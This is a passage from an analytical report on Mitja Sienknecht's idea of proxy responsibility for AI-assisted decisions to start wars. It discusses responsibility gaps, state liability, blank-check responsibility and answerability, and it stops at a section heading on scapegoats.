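# Mitja Sienknecht's concept of proxy responsibility for AI-assisted decisions to go to war

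## Why AI in decisions to go to war may leave nobody responsible

In the ethics of war and artificial intelligence, proxy responsibility means that a designated person answers for a decision that a machine made or shaped, because the machine cannot answer for it. Mitja Sienknecht, an international relations scholar at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), Germany, proposed it specifically for the decision to start a war in two articles, *Proxy responsibility* (2024) and *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* (2025). Both grew out of *Anticipating the Future of War*, a 2022–2025 research project led by Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics at the Australian National University. Erskine notes in the project's policy report, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), that a grant from the Australian Department of Defence funded the work.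 The project's 22 researchers included lawyers, philosophers, computer scientists and a major general.

The project studied the resort-to-force decision, meaning a state's decision on whether and when to start a war or a military intervention. The United Nations Charter restricts the resort to force, while international humanitarian law governs conduct once the fighting has begun. Most of the debate on military AI has been about conduct, especially autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. In *Computer says, “war”*, the introduction to the project's second collection of articles, Erskine and Miller (2026) ask scholars and governments to consider the resort to force as well.

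### How AI could enter the decision

Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways AI could be used in decisions to go to war. In automated self-defence, a state authorises a system to detect an attack and respond to it without a human decision at that moment. The state might then end up at war because two navies' uncrewed submarines reacted to each other, or because a program retaliated for a cyber attack. A decision-support system supplies analyses, predictions or recommendations, and a leader decides what to do with them.

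Governments have shown some caution about automation, at least with nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear use, and Britain, France and the United States made a similar pledge in 2022. Negotiators have hardly addressed software that only advises the people making decisions.

Armed forces are adopting general-purpose models for analysis and planning. In 2025 the US Department of War announced that its new internal platform, GenAI.mil, would carry a government version of Google's Gemini, and Google dropped its pledge not to design AI for weapons. Scale AI offers the US military a version of Meta's Llama model for planning operations and studying an adversary's vulnerabilities. Contractors have reportedly tested tools that forecast an adversary's attacks. None of these examples involves a head of government choosing war on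 a model's advice. Erskine and Miller call a more direct role for AI in such choices “imminent and inevitable”, but later in the same article they call it speculative. They give good evidence that AI is used in the intelligence and planning that reach leaders, but weaker evidence for its use in the final deliberation.

In an invented example, a defence ministry uses a decision-support system to analyse satellite images, intercepted radio traffic and rail movements. The system classifies a neighbour's troop movements as preparation for an attack, with high probability. An analyst has an hour to check the result and finds no evidence against it. The chief of staff recommends striking before the neighbour does, and the head of government gives the order. But the troops were on exercise, and now several hundred people are dead and the two countries are at war.

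### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible, but nobody meets the conditions for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for a growing class of machine actions over which "nobody has enough control" to assume the responsibility. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), list the usual conditions for responsibility in standard theories: the person caused the outcome, acted intentionally, and had control and knowledge. If she lacked control or knowledge, blaming her seems unfair. The machine may have caused the harm yet not be something anyone can sensibly blame.

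Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in his 2007 paper “Killer Robots”. He argued that programmers are not responsible for what a learning system does, because it comes to act on what it has learned as much as on its original code, so they can neither control nor predict the result. Commanders are not responsible either, in his view, because their orders no longer determine which target the machine attacks. He also ruled out the machine, since Sparrow thinks that only something with inner states as complex as a person's, and able to express them to others, could bear the blame. Heather Roff, who also writes about autonomous weapons, reached much the same conclusion.

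Sparrow's reasoning concerns a weapon that fires by itself, so it fits automated self-defence well. It fits the troop-movement case less well, because the head of government had full control over whether to strike. She lacked knowledge and had no way to check the one assessment on which her decision depended. If decision support creates a responsibility gap, it does so more through ignorance than through loss of control, and much depends on how far ignorance excuses the decision-maker.

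### Sienknecht's argument

Sienknecht holds that a gap does open. Her abstracts and her brief for the policy report contain the argument in pieces, and a reconstruction would put them in this order:

1. An AI system is not a moral agent, that is, something that can understand moral reasons, act on them and properly bear responsibility.
2. Because these systems are opaque and many people have a hand in them, nobody can attribute a machine's decision to any one individual.
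3. Lethal force with no responsible subject behind it is ethically unacceptable.
4. States that bring AI into decisions on war must therefore do something about the gap.

Sienknecht makes the claims about agency, opacity and many hands in her 2025 article. She makes the moral claim in *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024), an abstract for a British International Studies Association conference, where she rejects lethal violence “without a responsible subject to blame for any wrongdoing”.

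Opacity here means that the people who build and use a machine-learning system often cannot say why it produced a particular output. The problem of many hands, which can arise without computers, is that when many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it is difficult to hold any of them responsible for the whole. AI adds more people, some of whom are easy to overlook. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) discusses integrators, who fit an AI system into an existing organisation and stand between its developers and its users. In the invented example, integrators might have set the probability at which the system raises an alarm, a choice that neither the programmers nor the head of government ever saw. The problem is worse in real bureaucracies, which can have many more parts. The US intelligence community has 18 organisations, and Erskine and Miller think different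 ones will probably run their own AI systems, so a president in a crisis could receive contradictory assessments from several systems.

Sienknecht uses the term "socio-technical responsibility gap" for what results when a machine that cannot be responsible is used in an organisation where responsibility is already spread thinly across many people. She proposes that designated people take responsibility for the machine's part in the decision, with an advisory oversight body to make this possible.

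She also argues that decision-support systems are likely to face little outside pressure, because they are less visible than autonomous weapons and so stay out of public debate. The same technology has civilian uses, so it also meets less scrutiny while companies are developing it. Erskine and Miller, who report this point, add that the declaration on military AI that 51 states signed in 2023 treats the technology as a matter of weapons systems and humanitarian law. A “Blueprint for Action” that 61 states supported in Seoul a year later goes somewhat further, since it mentions the UN Charter and the risk that AI lowers the threshold of conflict. Sienknecht wants an international ban on fully autonomous weapons, but even a successful ban would not cover decision support. With so little scrutiny, outsiders may never learn that an AI system contributed to a war, and national security secrecy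 makes this more likely. This does not itself create a responsibility gap, but it can keep one hidden.

### Moral agency is not capability

For Erskine, a moral agent is an entity that can deliberate, reflect on its reasons for acting, revise them for reasons of its own, and act on the result. Forecasting skill is not one of these abilities, so an AI system could forecast wars better than any analyst without being a moral agent or owing anyone a justification. Erskine also counts most states and many other organisations as moral agents, so her test does not require consciousness. A state has an identity beyond the sum of its members' identities, procedures for reaching and reviewing decisions, and the means to carry them out.

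Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a machine could ever pass such a test, but leaders could act as if one had before the question is settled. Oimann and Tollon cite recent empirical research in which people tend to attribute moral responsibility to nonhuman agents. Erskine calls the corresponding danger in war “the risk of misplaced responsibility”, the reassuring illusion that a tool can bear responsibility in place of its users. The head of government in the example could tell parliament that the system had got it wrong, and half believe that this settled who was responsible.

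### Leaders who cannot check the advice

Erskine holds that guidance from a decision-support system “neither redirects nor dilutes” the responsibility of a state's political and military leaders and of its relevant executive and legislative bodies, and she wants governments to say so explicitly. On this view, the system changes only leaders' sense of their responsibility.

Lukas Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) comes to the same conclusion from the tradition of military command. He argues that human judgement under stress has always been opaque, and that an AI system that logs what it evaluated may provide a better record than a general's memory. In his view, a commander who uses a system that nobody can reliably understand in the circumstances is culpable for using it. Filler extends this to decisions on pre-emptive war. A leader who sees a confident prediction of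 attack may feel that the technology compelled the strike, but it remains her choice. He accepts that an accountability gap can exist, but attributes it to “deliberate or negligent institutional choice” rather than to anything inherent in AI.

Filler's best illustration is a naval captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship collides with another through negligence. The navy relieves her of command anyway. Filler explains that commanders must build organisations that can act responsibly without constant supervision, and failing to do so is often a fair criticism. But the navy might still remove a captain who had trained her crew impeccably, because it decided long ago who answers for a ship. This rule assigns responsibility in advance, which is fairly close to what Sienknecht asks for, but removing the captain under it does not show that she was morally at fault.

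Erskine's confidence is in slight tension with other findings from her project. Erskine and Miller warn that leaders may end up "merely endorsing computer-generated outputs" that they can neither understand nor effectively audit. In the policy report, Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis hold that AI will inevitably bypass or cut existing lines of accountability, and they urge states to anticipate this so that they can re-establish those lines. These views are consistent if responsibility can stay where it was but become much harder to locate. Sarah Logan, another member of the project, treats the difficulty as one of evidence. She proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law so that investigators can apportion accountability even without internal records or certainty about what happened. If her method works, opacity will make investigations harder but won't excuse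 leaders.

Sienknecht's reasoning is weak here, because people may still be responsible for a decision that cannot be attributed to any one individual. The analyst, the chief of staff and the head of government may each be responsible for what they did, and jointly responsible for the strike. Sienknecht is more careful in her policy brief than in her abstract. In the brief she refers to a “potential” gap and to the absence of a “clearly responsible human agent”, which allows for people who are responsible but have not been identified. Read that way, the argument is easier to accept, and the gap is at least partly a lack of clarity that better organisation could remove.

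The hardest case for Erskine and Filler is reasonable reliance. Suppose the system had passed every test and been right for years, the analyst did all that an hour allowed, and waiting carried a real risk of losing the country's air force on the ground. The head of government and everyone under her then made a mistake that a careful person could have made. Erskine and Filler would insist that the decision was still hers. But that doesn't settle whether she deserves blame for getting it wrong, and talk of a responsibility gap seems most justified here.

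### Philosophers who deny the gap

Even then, some philosophers would say that someone is responsible. Oimann and Tollon describe several arguments for this view. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander with no control over a particular harm still controls the risk of it, and that this is enough to make the commander responsible. On this view, the head of government in the example is responsible because she chose to run her country's defence on a system that could be wrong. The argument is convincing if the leader was reckless, but less so if the risk was worth taking, because people do not usually deserve blame for justified risks that turn out badly.

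Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from how people actually hold one another responsible. Tigard stresses that these practices are varied and flexible. Demanding an explanation from someone, for instance, is different from punishing her, so if one response fails, others may still be possible. For Coeckelbergh, responsibility is a relation to other people, and a leader owes an answer to those her decision affects. Oimann and Tollon trace the disagreement with Sparrow to an older one about whether people hold someone responsible because she already is, or whether being responsible consists in how people respond to her. They found no author who took the second, practice-based view and also believed in a responsibility gap. Much of the disagreement about AI is therefore about what responsibility is, which facts about military software cannot settle. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous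 Technologies* (2025) also defends the view that autonomous AI causes no responsibility gap.

Another objection is that some machine-caused harms are accidents for which nobody is responsible, and that this is not so terrible. On this view, the wish to find a culprit is a retributive instinct that people should distrust. Steven Kraaijeveld has argued that such instincts are a poor guide to who deserves blame. The objection challenges Sienknecht's claim that lethal force without a responsible subject is unacceptable. It may well be right about a fault in a factory robot, but it applies poorly to war, because a state that attacks another owes a justification to its own citizens and to other states. Britain, for example, held a public inquiry into its reasons for invading Iraq in 2003. A software error might explain how a war began, but it would not justify the war.

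### The state as the responsible party

International lawyers focus on the responsibility of states. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, starts from the rule that a state can act only through people, so the law must attribute a person's act or omission to it. An operator who formally supervises an AI system but cannot influence the outcome may supply no such act. Boutin argues that wrongful conduct involving AI can always be traced to human choices, even when the operator's own conduct matters less. A state can incur responsibility as early as development or procurement, before anyone uses the system. A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct, make reparation and, where appropriate, guarantee that it will not happen again.

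Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, examines AI errors that start wars, such as those caused by a badly trained system, by data an enemy has poisoned, or by two states' systems interacting in ways nobody intended. She concludes in her brief for Erskine's policy report that such errors will probably breach the law on the use of force, unless the state made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or some other recognised circumstance excuses it. In the troop-movement example, if everyone relied on the system reasonably, the state may escape legal responsibility for the same reason its leader escapes moral blame, which would leave the neighbour whose soldiers died without a claim against anyone.

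Automated self-defence raises a separate legal question, because a submarine might fire when no human meant it to. Most commentators think a state violates the UN Charter's prohibition on force only if it intends to use force. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* concludes instead, from a study of state practice, that responsibility is objective and does not depend on intention. If that is correct, a state cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that the machine acted unexpectedly. The invented strike is different because the head of government intended it and was mistaken only about the need for it.

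Deeks and Boutin move the question of responsibility to an institution, without denying that a gap may exist among individuals. Boutin expressly treats the responsibility of states and of individuals as complementary. Erskine's view of organisations adds a moral basis to the legal one. Only an organised body can wage war, so the state can deserve blame in its own right, while the individuals inside it remain responsible for their own contributions. But if a tribunal found against the attacking state in the example, taxpayers would fund the reparations, and the judgment would leave open whether the analyst, the chief of staff or the head of government bore any responsibility.

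## What proxy responsibility means and what it rests on

Sienknecht wants individuals, and not only the state, to answer for what a machine contributed to a war. In the abstract of her 2025 article, she defines proxy responsibility as one actor taking responsibility for the decisions of "another actor or synthetic agent" that cannot bear responsibility for them. A parent does something similar when she apologises and pays for a window that her three-year-old broke. Even if she was watching carefully, she takes responsibility because the child is too young to do so.

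In automated self-defence, the proxy is clearly responsible for the machine's decision to fire, but a decision-support system does not decide to go to war. In the troop-movement example, the system's only decision, if it made one, was to classify the movements as preparation for an attack. A proxy would be responsible for that classification, while the head of government would be responsible for the strike in the ordinary way, because she ordered it. Sienknecht blurs this difference in her brief for Erskine's policy report, where she applies the concept to decisions "made or influenced by AI systems", even though a human still makes the decisions that AI only influences.

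The definition also requires that the machine cannot be responsible, but this is true of every tool, including landmines, for which armies do not appoint proxies. Filler objects that the ethical problem with AI is the risk that its behaviour is too unpredictable, not its lack of responsibility. Müller and colleagues give a better account of what sets AI apart. They point out that these systems work partly independently and base their recommendations on patterns they have found themselves. An analyst who read the satellite images could explain and defend her judgement. When a machine takes over that work, there is still a judgement, but no longer an analyst who can answer for it.

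In the brief, Sienknecht says that "second-order" or indirect responsibility is needed, but doesn't define the term further. On a plausible reading, people have first-order responsibility for what they did themselves, and second-order responsibility for what something else did, because of their relation to it. If an integrator set the alarm threshold carelessly, first-order responsibility already covers her carelessness. Second-order responsibility adds something only if she, or someone else, must answer for the false alarm even though the threshold was sensible.

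### How it differs from similar ideas in law and philosophy

Under vicarious liability, the law makes one party pay for a wrong that another committed. If a courier on her round knocks down a cyclist through careless driving, the cyclist can sue the courier's employer, even if the employer trained her well. As with proxy responsibility, the party held responsible need not be at fault. But the courier was at fault, the cyclist can usually sue her too, and the employer's liability depends on hers. An AI system cannot commit a legal wrong, so no one could be vicariously liable for what it did unless legislators changed the rule. The cyclist also gets only money, whereas Sienknecht is looking for someone who is morally responsible.

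Command responsibility makes a military commander criminally responsible for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, of murders, rapes and pillaging that his troops had committed in the Central African Republic. Two years later the appeals judges acquitted him, holding that the trial court was wrong to find that he had failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. The doctrine therefore depends on the commander's own failure, and a proxy who relied on a well-tested system may not have failed at anything. It also presupposes subordinates who can commit crimes. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, notes that in AI-assisted targeting a commander may also have only seconds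 to authorise a strike, which gives her little chance to prevent anything.

Philosophers speak of proxy agency when one agent acts for another with her authority. When an authorised ambassador signs a treaty, for instance, her signature binds her government. The proxy in this example is the one who acts, whereas in Sienknecht's concept the machine acts and the proxy is the human who answers for it. The case closest to proxy agency is a head of government who authorises a system to return fire on her behalf. Even then, the system does not understand its instructions as an ambassador does, and Sienknecht's proxies could include people who never authorised the machine to do anything.

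### From identifying responsibility to establishing it

In her first article on the subject, Sienknecht (2024) wrote that because the AI itself cannot be morally responsible, "we must identify responsibility relations" in the structures around it. She also used "identify" in *Proxy Responsibility for AI-based Decisions in the Resort-to-Force*, a conference abstract from June 2025, where the proxies are to "substitute for the missing human actor". In the policy brief and her 2025 article, she writes of "establishing" these relations instead.

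If the relations already exist and only need to be identified, the responsibility gap is a lack of information, and Sienknecht's view would be close to that of Erskine, who thinks that AI does not change leaders' responsibility. If someone has to establish the relations, a state that has not yet done so has a real responsibility gap.

Responsibility also has to be established in advance. After the strike in the example, an inquiry could identify who had tested the system, but it could not fairly appoint someone to answer for the system's errors. The later wording therefore suits Sienknecht's case for new institutions better. It also commits her to the harder claim that appointing people can make them responsible for something they did not do.

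### The theory of responsibility in world politics

In *Conceptualizing responsibility in world politics* (2023), Sienknecht and Antje Vetterlein of the University of Münster had already offered a theory of how to assign responsibility when nobody can find a guilty party. Sienknecht does not cite this theory in the abstracts of her proxy articles or in her policy brief, so its connection to proxy responsibility is this report's reconstruction. The reconstruction is based on shared terms, such as "responsibility relations" and "many hands", and on the 2023 article's mention of AI and autonomous weapons among the problems to which the theory could apply.

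Retrospective responsibility means answering for harm already done, and prospective responsibility means a duty to see to what happens next. Sienknecht and Vetterlein think political debate relies too heavily on the retrospective kind. Their main example is climate change, to which so many actors contribute that nobody can settle each one's share of the blame. If blame is the only ground for a duty to act, the result is stalemate.

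They describe responsibility as a triangle. Its corners are a subject who is responsible, an object to whom the subject owes something, and an authority that can judge and punish. In a simple legal case, a person harms someone, the victim appeals to the law, and a court hears the person's justification and may impose a penalty. Around the triangle is the "expectational environment", the debate in which people say who they think should answer for what. This debate matters most when the subject, object or authority is missing.

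Proxy responsibility, as Sienknecht defines it, identifies only the subject, the one who is responsible. In the troop-movement example, the object would be the neighbouring state and the families of the dead, and the authority might be a court, the UN Security Council or the attacking state's own parliament. Each of these bodies would demand different things of a proxy. A parliament could remove her from office, but the families abroad have no vote in it. If no authority can demand an answer, a government could name a proxy who never has to account for the decision.

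Sienknecht and Vetterlein sort cases by whether fixed rules exist and whether the link between the actors and the harm is direct or diffuse. This gives four types of responsibility, each with a typical gap and a principle that could help to fill it:

| Type | Rules | Link | Typical gap | Who should take responsibility | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Fixed | Direct | Actors ignore the rules and nobody enforces them | Whoever caused the harm (contribution) | Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
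| Prescribed | Fixed | Diffuse | Actors dispute whose job it is to act | Whoever is able to change the situation (capacity) | NATO's intervention in Kosovo |
| Structural | Missing or unclear | Direct | No rule covers the harm | Whoever gained from the injustice (benefit) | Former colonial powers and their colonies |
| Discursive | Missing or unclear | Diffuse | The problem is too new or too poorly understood | Whoever has some link to the harm (connectedness) | Cloning and AI |

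Someone who applies the method first decides which type a case belongs to, names the gap, and then brings the matching principle into public debate. This produces arguments about who should act that others can contest. Sienknecht and Vetterlein accept that several principles may apply to one case, and that this can increase uncertainty or help actors shift responsibility to others.

They class AI as discursive, since it has few rules and it is unclear whether the user, the producer, the state or an international organisation should answer for it. AI in decisions to go to war is harder to classify, because the UN Charter has fixed rules on the use of force but hardly any rules cover the part software may play in the decision. If the troop-movement case is prescribed, the capacity principle assigns responsibility to the people who could have kept the system out of use, such as the defence minister.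 If it is discursive, the connectedness principle extends responsibility much further, to the company that sold the system and perhaps to the investors who financed it.

The larger difficulty is that the principles of capacity and benefit assign duties rather than blame. Sienknecht and Vetterlein say this explicitly about benefit, where a state can owe something because it profited from an injustice, even if it did not cause it. Their theory therefore supports prospective duties well. Someone must test the system, tell leaders about its limits and be able to switch it off, and it makes sense to give these tasks to people with the power and knowledge to do them.

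The theory helps much less in deciding whom to blame after people have been killed. But Sienknecht's moral objection in *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* was to lethal violence for which nobody can be blamed. A minister who had good reasons for approving a system she could have rejected may owe the victims an explanation and compensation without being blameworthy. If proxy responsibility rests on this theory, it is best understood as a way of assigning duties before a war and the duty to answer for it afterwards, which leaves part of Sienknecht's objection unanswered.

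### Developers, integrators and users

Sienknecht places AI within the political, military and economic systems and expects the people involved to have different layers of responsibility. In the policy brief she adds the legal system. A defence ministry, an army and a software company would each have their own layer, and a single alarm might pass through all three.

Müller and colleagues divide people by task into developers, integrators and users. A lawyer or a privacy expert could belong to any of these groups, and a few very experienced people belong to more than one. Users of a system for decisions on war range from intelligence analysts to heads of government.

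Developers are the first people involved, and Chiodo, Müller and Sienknecht (2024) argue in *Educating AI developers to prevent harmful path dependency* that many of them have only a rudimentary ethical understanding of their AI, and that small flaws can grow into harmful machine-made decisions. Müller and colleagues note that a war contains many decisions to use force but only one decision to start it, and that each new war usually involves a new enemy, so even conscientious developers have few relevant cases to train a system on. If the ministry in the example had bought an off-the-shelf language model, it could have adjusted the model only slightly and would have received almost no documentation. The model's developers might work for a foreign company that never intended it for this use, which would make them poor candidates for proxies.

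Integrators are easy to miss because people notice their work mainly when it goes wrong or nobody does it. Müller and colleagues give the example of senior US officials who discussed an impending attack in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The encryption worked, but one official had accidentally added a journalist to the chat because his phone had stored the wrong number. Müller and colleagues think that well-trained integrators would have spotted the danger of running such a discussion on an ordinary phone.

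Integrators may know a system's weaknesses better than anyone else in government, but they often have little power. Politicians and generals can overrule them, or dismiss them if they are outside contractors, and Müller and colleagues warn that the difference in rank can keep them silent. If the state named an integrator as proxy for a false alarm, she might have to answer for it even though her superiors had ignored her warning. The capacity principle counts against choosing an integrator, since it assigns responsibility to people who can change things.

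One can infer from these groups who would be responsible for what in the troop-movement example. The chief developer would answer for how often the model mistakes an exercise for an attack, and the chief integrator for the alarm threshold and how the screen displayed the probability. The analyst would answer for the hour's check, the chief of staff for the recommendation, and the head of government for the strike. Nearly all of this is first-order responsibility for doing one's own job. If everyone did their job well, there would still be no one to answer for the false classification itself. The defence minister who approved the system for this purpose is probably the best proxy, because she could have refused it and parliament can question her about it.

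Even a well-chosen proxy might never be held to account, because it is hard to show that the machine was wrong. Müller and colleagues compare AI with encryption, where a failure becomes apparent when the enemy reads a message and acts on it. Nobody can compare a decision to start a war with what would have happened without it. They mention a pre-emptive strike based on an AI reading of troop movements as a case that is almost impossible to test. In the invented example the troops really were on exercise, but a real government could insist that the attack was coming and that its strike had prevented it.

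Some of the measures that Müller and colleagues suggest for language models would make this kind of denial harder. Integrators could log all of the system's inputs and outputs, and require several people to verify its advice independently before an attack. Müller and colleagues also want integrators to advise the government to have a restitution policy ready in case it attacks without justification. A proxy could take charge of such a policy, which would give victims some restitution even if nobody turned out to be at fault.

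### More autonomy, more proxies

Sienknecht argues that the more autonomous machines become, "the denser the web of proxy responsibility relations" around them must be. The abstract contains no further argument for this, but the likely reason is that each step a machine takes over removes a person who could have answered for that step. Müller and colleagues recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in 1983 judged a computer's report of American missiles to be a false alarm. A fully automated system would have no one in Petrov's position, which would leave only the people who approved the system, set its firing conditions, tested it, or could shut it down to answer for what it did. When a system only supports the decision, the leader who makes the final choice can still answer for it, so fewer proxies are needed.

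A denser web could easily recreate the problem of many hands, since it adds people to a decision that already involves too many, but this depends on how the state assigns responsibility within it. If ten officials all sign the same general approval, each can point to the other nine. An investigator would know whom to ask if one official answered for the sensors, another for the firing conditions and another for the power to abort. Even then, every official might show that her own part was in order, leaving no one responsible for the war as a whole. The web would need someone at its centre who answers for the combined result and is senior enough to stop the system from entering service.

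Adding more proxies does not give anyone more control at the moment of firing. If an uncrewed submarine fires two seconds after it detects a threat, twelve responsible officials are no more able to stop the shot than one. Holding them all responsible can give them a reason to be careful beforehand, which is useful but does not replace an officer who can doubt the computer's output.

That limit may explain why Sienknecht also wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons systems "without a human in the loop", which she calls ethically untenable in her policy brief. A ban fits her account only if proxies stop being enough at some level of autonomy, because otherwise a weapon with no human control would simply require a great many proxies. She comes close to admitting this limit in *Proxy Responsibility for AI-based Decisions in the Resort-to-Force*, where she concedes that "a substitute is never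 as good as the original".

It is less clear where that level lies. Erskine and Miller distinguish between a human "in the loop", who makes the decision, a human "on the loop", who watches the system act and can abort, and a system that runs with no human involvement after setup. A missile defence system that fires by itself while an officer watches has a human on the loop but not in it. Sienknecht's phrase about the loop, if taken literally, implies that such a system should be prohibited, but the words "fully autonomous" suggest that she means only systems with no human involvement.

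On the stricter reading, the ban would cover most automated self-defence. Proxy responsibility would then apply mainly to decision support, where by her reasoning the web can be thinnest. On the looser reading, states could keep automated defences under supervision, and these would need the densest webs. Until states agree on a ban, they could also name proxies for any fully autonomous weapons they deploy. But a government that wanted to keep such weapons could then cite its list of proxies as evidence that a ban was unnecessary.

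## Can a person take responsibility for what a machine decided?

The main philosophical objection to Sienknecht's proposal is that appointing someone as a proxy cannot make her responsible. Standard theories of responsibility require both control and knowledge, and a proxy may have had no control over the machine's output and no way of knowing that it was wrong. If a patient dies because a nurse injected him from a bottle that the manufacturer mislabelled, few people would blame the nurse, who controlled the syringe but did not know what was in the bottle. She would be no more at fault even if her hospital had announced beforehand that she would answer for mislabelled bottles.

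*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) defines the control condition exactly. A person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the decision process, she had a strategy that would have prevented it. In one example, a president authorises a launch and officers must then turn their keys. If an officer refuses, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because nobody could have ensured the launch. A procedure is "gap-free" only if, however it ends, at least one person could have prevented that ending. Calling an officer a proxy would not close the gap, because she still could not ensure the launch.

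This definition leaves out knowledge, which is the larger problem with decision support because software can shape what people see before they decide. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of search engines, which influence what users see by ranking results. In the troop-movement case, the system may have selected the satellite images that the analyst used to check its conclusion.

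### Four meanings of "responsible"

The objection is stronger against some kinds of responsibility than others. Someone responsible for a death may deserve blame, owe the family an explanation or compensation, or have a duty to prevent similar deaths.

A person cannot come to deserve blame by volunteering for it or by having a government assign it to her. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) distinguish between whether a person is responsible, whether it is fitting to hold her responsible, and whether anyone actually does. A prime minister who sacks a proxy after a disaster holds the proxy responsible, whether or not the proxy was at fault.

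A duty to compensate is much easier to take on. Insurers pay for fires they did not start, and a state can promise in advance to pay for its software's mistakes. A duty to prevent harm can come with a job, as a lifeguard's does. Buddeberg (2026) treats responsibility for the use of AI as shared. The paper draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that people who take part in an unjust social structure share a duty to change it even if none of them is to blame. Shared duties are easy to neglect, which is a good reason to name someone who must carry them out.

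It is less obvious that a person can take on the duty to explain, since people normally explain their own conduct. A proxy could say how the ministry tested the system and why it trusted the result. She might be unable to explain the classification itself because, as Erskine and Davis warn, nobody can audit some of the steps by which a machine-learning system reaches a decision. Better logs would help her, but Filler distinguishes accountability from traceability, the technical ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output. An engineer could reconstruct every step without being accountable to the families of the dead.

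### The "blank check"

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, proposed something close to proxy responsibility nine years before Sienknecht. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war. They propose that a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous robots do, even if this agreement is her only connection to their actions. They call this "blank check" responsibility. The office brings prestige, and in return its holder gives up part of her freedom without being able to predict what will happen. A commander who took the post would have to accept the responsibility, including blame and punishment.

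Champagne and Tonkens compare a commander's acceptance of blame with a patient's consent to the risks of an operation and with starting a job, which brings new duties. Neither comparison quite fits. The patient accepts risks to himself, while the commander accepts blame for harm to others. An employee does take on duties, but she deserves blame only if she neglects them.

A critic writing in 2022 granted, for the sake of argument, that AI creates responsibility gaps, but denied that a blank check could close them. Blame implies fault. A commander who was at fault, for instance because she sent out robots she knew to be unreliable, deserves blame whether or not she signed anything, and her signature does not make blame appropriate if she was not at fault. A commander without fault is like the lorry driver in an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who runs over a child through no fault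 of his own. The same reasoning applies to punishment, because a criminal conviction also condemns the offender.

Strict liability, under which the law punishes people without proof of fault, offers little support for holding a commander responsible when her robots massacre people who are surrendering. Strict liability offences are usually minor, carry little stigma and fall on those who profit from a risky activity, and none of this is true of her case. Her consent would make strict liability fairer only if she had a real choice, and when she takes the post she cannot foresee what the robots will do. If she could refuse responsibility case by case, she would be free to leave the responsibility gap open. The critic concludes that Champagne and Tonkens cannot give the commander enough choice to be fair to her and still ensure that someone is responsible.

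This argument is convincing about blame and punishment, but an official can lose her post without being blamed or punished. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in 1982, three days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and accepted responsibility for his department's failure to foresee the invasion. An official inquiry later found no grounds to blame the government for Argentina's decision to invade. Few people think that finding made his resignation a mistake. A state could reasonably make the risk of having to resign in this way part of a proxy's job.

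Like Champagne and Tonkens, Sienknecht wants a human to answer for decisions a machine made. She expects a web of proxies rather than one senior figure, and she includes software that only advises. She is also less clear about whether proxies must agree to the role. In her 2025 abstract an actor "takes responsibility", which sounds voluntary, but in her policy brief others assign it. If the state can appoint proxies without their consent, they have even less choice than the holder of a blank check, so it matters more that the role does not include blame.

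### Taking on a duty to answer

The critic of the blank check argues that people can still make themselves answerable for what an AI system did. They would then owe the victims an explanation, and perhaps an apology, continued concern for their welfare, and steps to prevent a repetition. People could take this on before or after the harm, simply by declaring that they do.

The argument relies on an analogy with promising. The philosopher David Owens holds that promises bind because people have an interest in authority over what others owe them. Someone whose friend has promised to help them move house can insist on the help or release the friend from the promise. Similarly, people harmed by an AI system have an interest in someone owing them an answer, which they can demand or choose not to pursue. A press release may contain the same information, but it does not give them that authority.

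Only people who had some part in developing or using the system can take on this duty. A stranger who claimed responsibility could not explain much or apologise meaningfully, and might seem to distract attention from those who should come forward. A person's answer is worth more to the victims the closer she was to the outcome and the more important her contribution.

Because nobody has to volunteer, the gap may remain open, so the critic suggests making answerability a condition of certain posts. This is less harsh than a blank check, because someone who has to explain herself still takes part in a moral conversation instead of merely suffering punishment without fault. Even philosophers who deny that AI causes responsibility gaps could accept this as a way to move responsibility from a group whose members each have a small share to one person whom the victims can address.

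Promises are made to someone, which causes trouble in war. If a defence ministry appoints a proxy in secret, she makes a commitment to her own government, and families across the border do not know they could demand anything from her. A state that wanted them to have a claim would need to announce the role publicly, even if it kept the details of the system secret.

With that condition, answerability suits proxy responsibility better than the blank check does. A defender of Sienknecht could answer the objection about control and knowledge by saying that a proxy owes an explanation, help with compensation and future precautions, and can owe all three without having controlled the machine. Sienknecht does not make this defence herself, and it does not provide the blameworthy person she asked for in *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility*.

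*Taking responsibility for the outcomes of autonomous technologies* (2025) defends taking responsibility even when others could not properly hold the person responsible. The philosopher Susan Wolf gives one reason to do so, comparing it to generosity. A driver who caused a death without fault and then walked away, saying correctly that he had done nothing wrong, would seem to lack something decent people have. This helps explain why a good minister might come forward after a mistaken war. But Sienknecht needs a firmer demand, because a state cannot rely on having an unusually decent minister when its software fails. Goetze's *Mind the Gap* offers a possible basis for one in the idea of "moral entanglement". On this view, a person can be so closely connected to a harm that she should answer for it even though she did not control it. The defence minister who approved a system would plausibly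 meet this standard, but an official she named only because a form required a name would not.

### The danger of scapegoats

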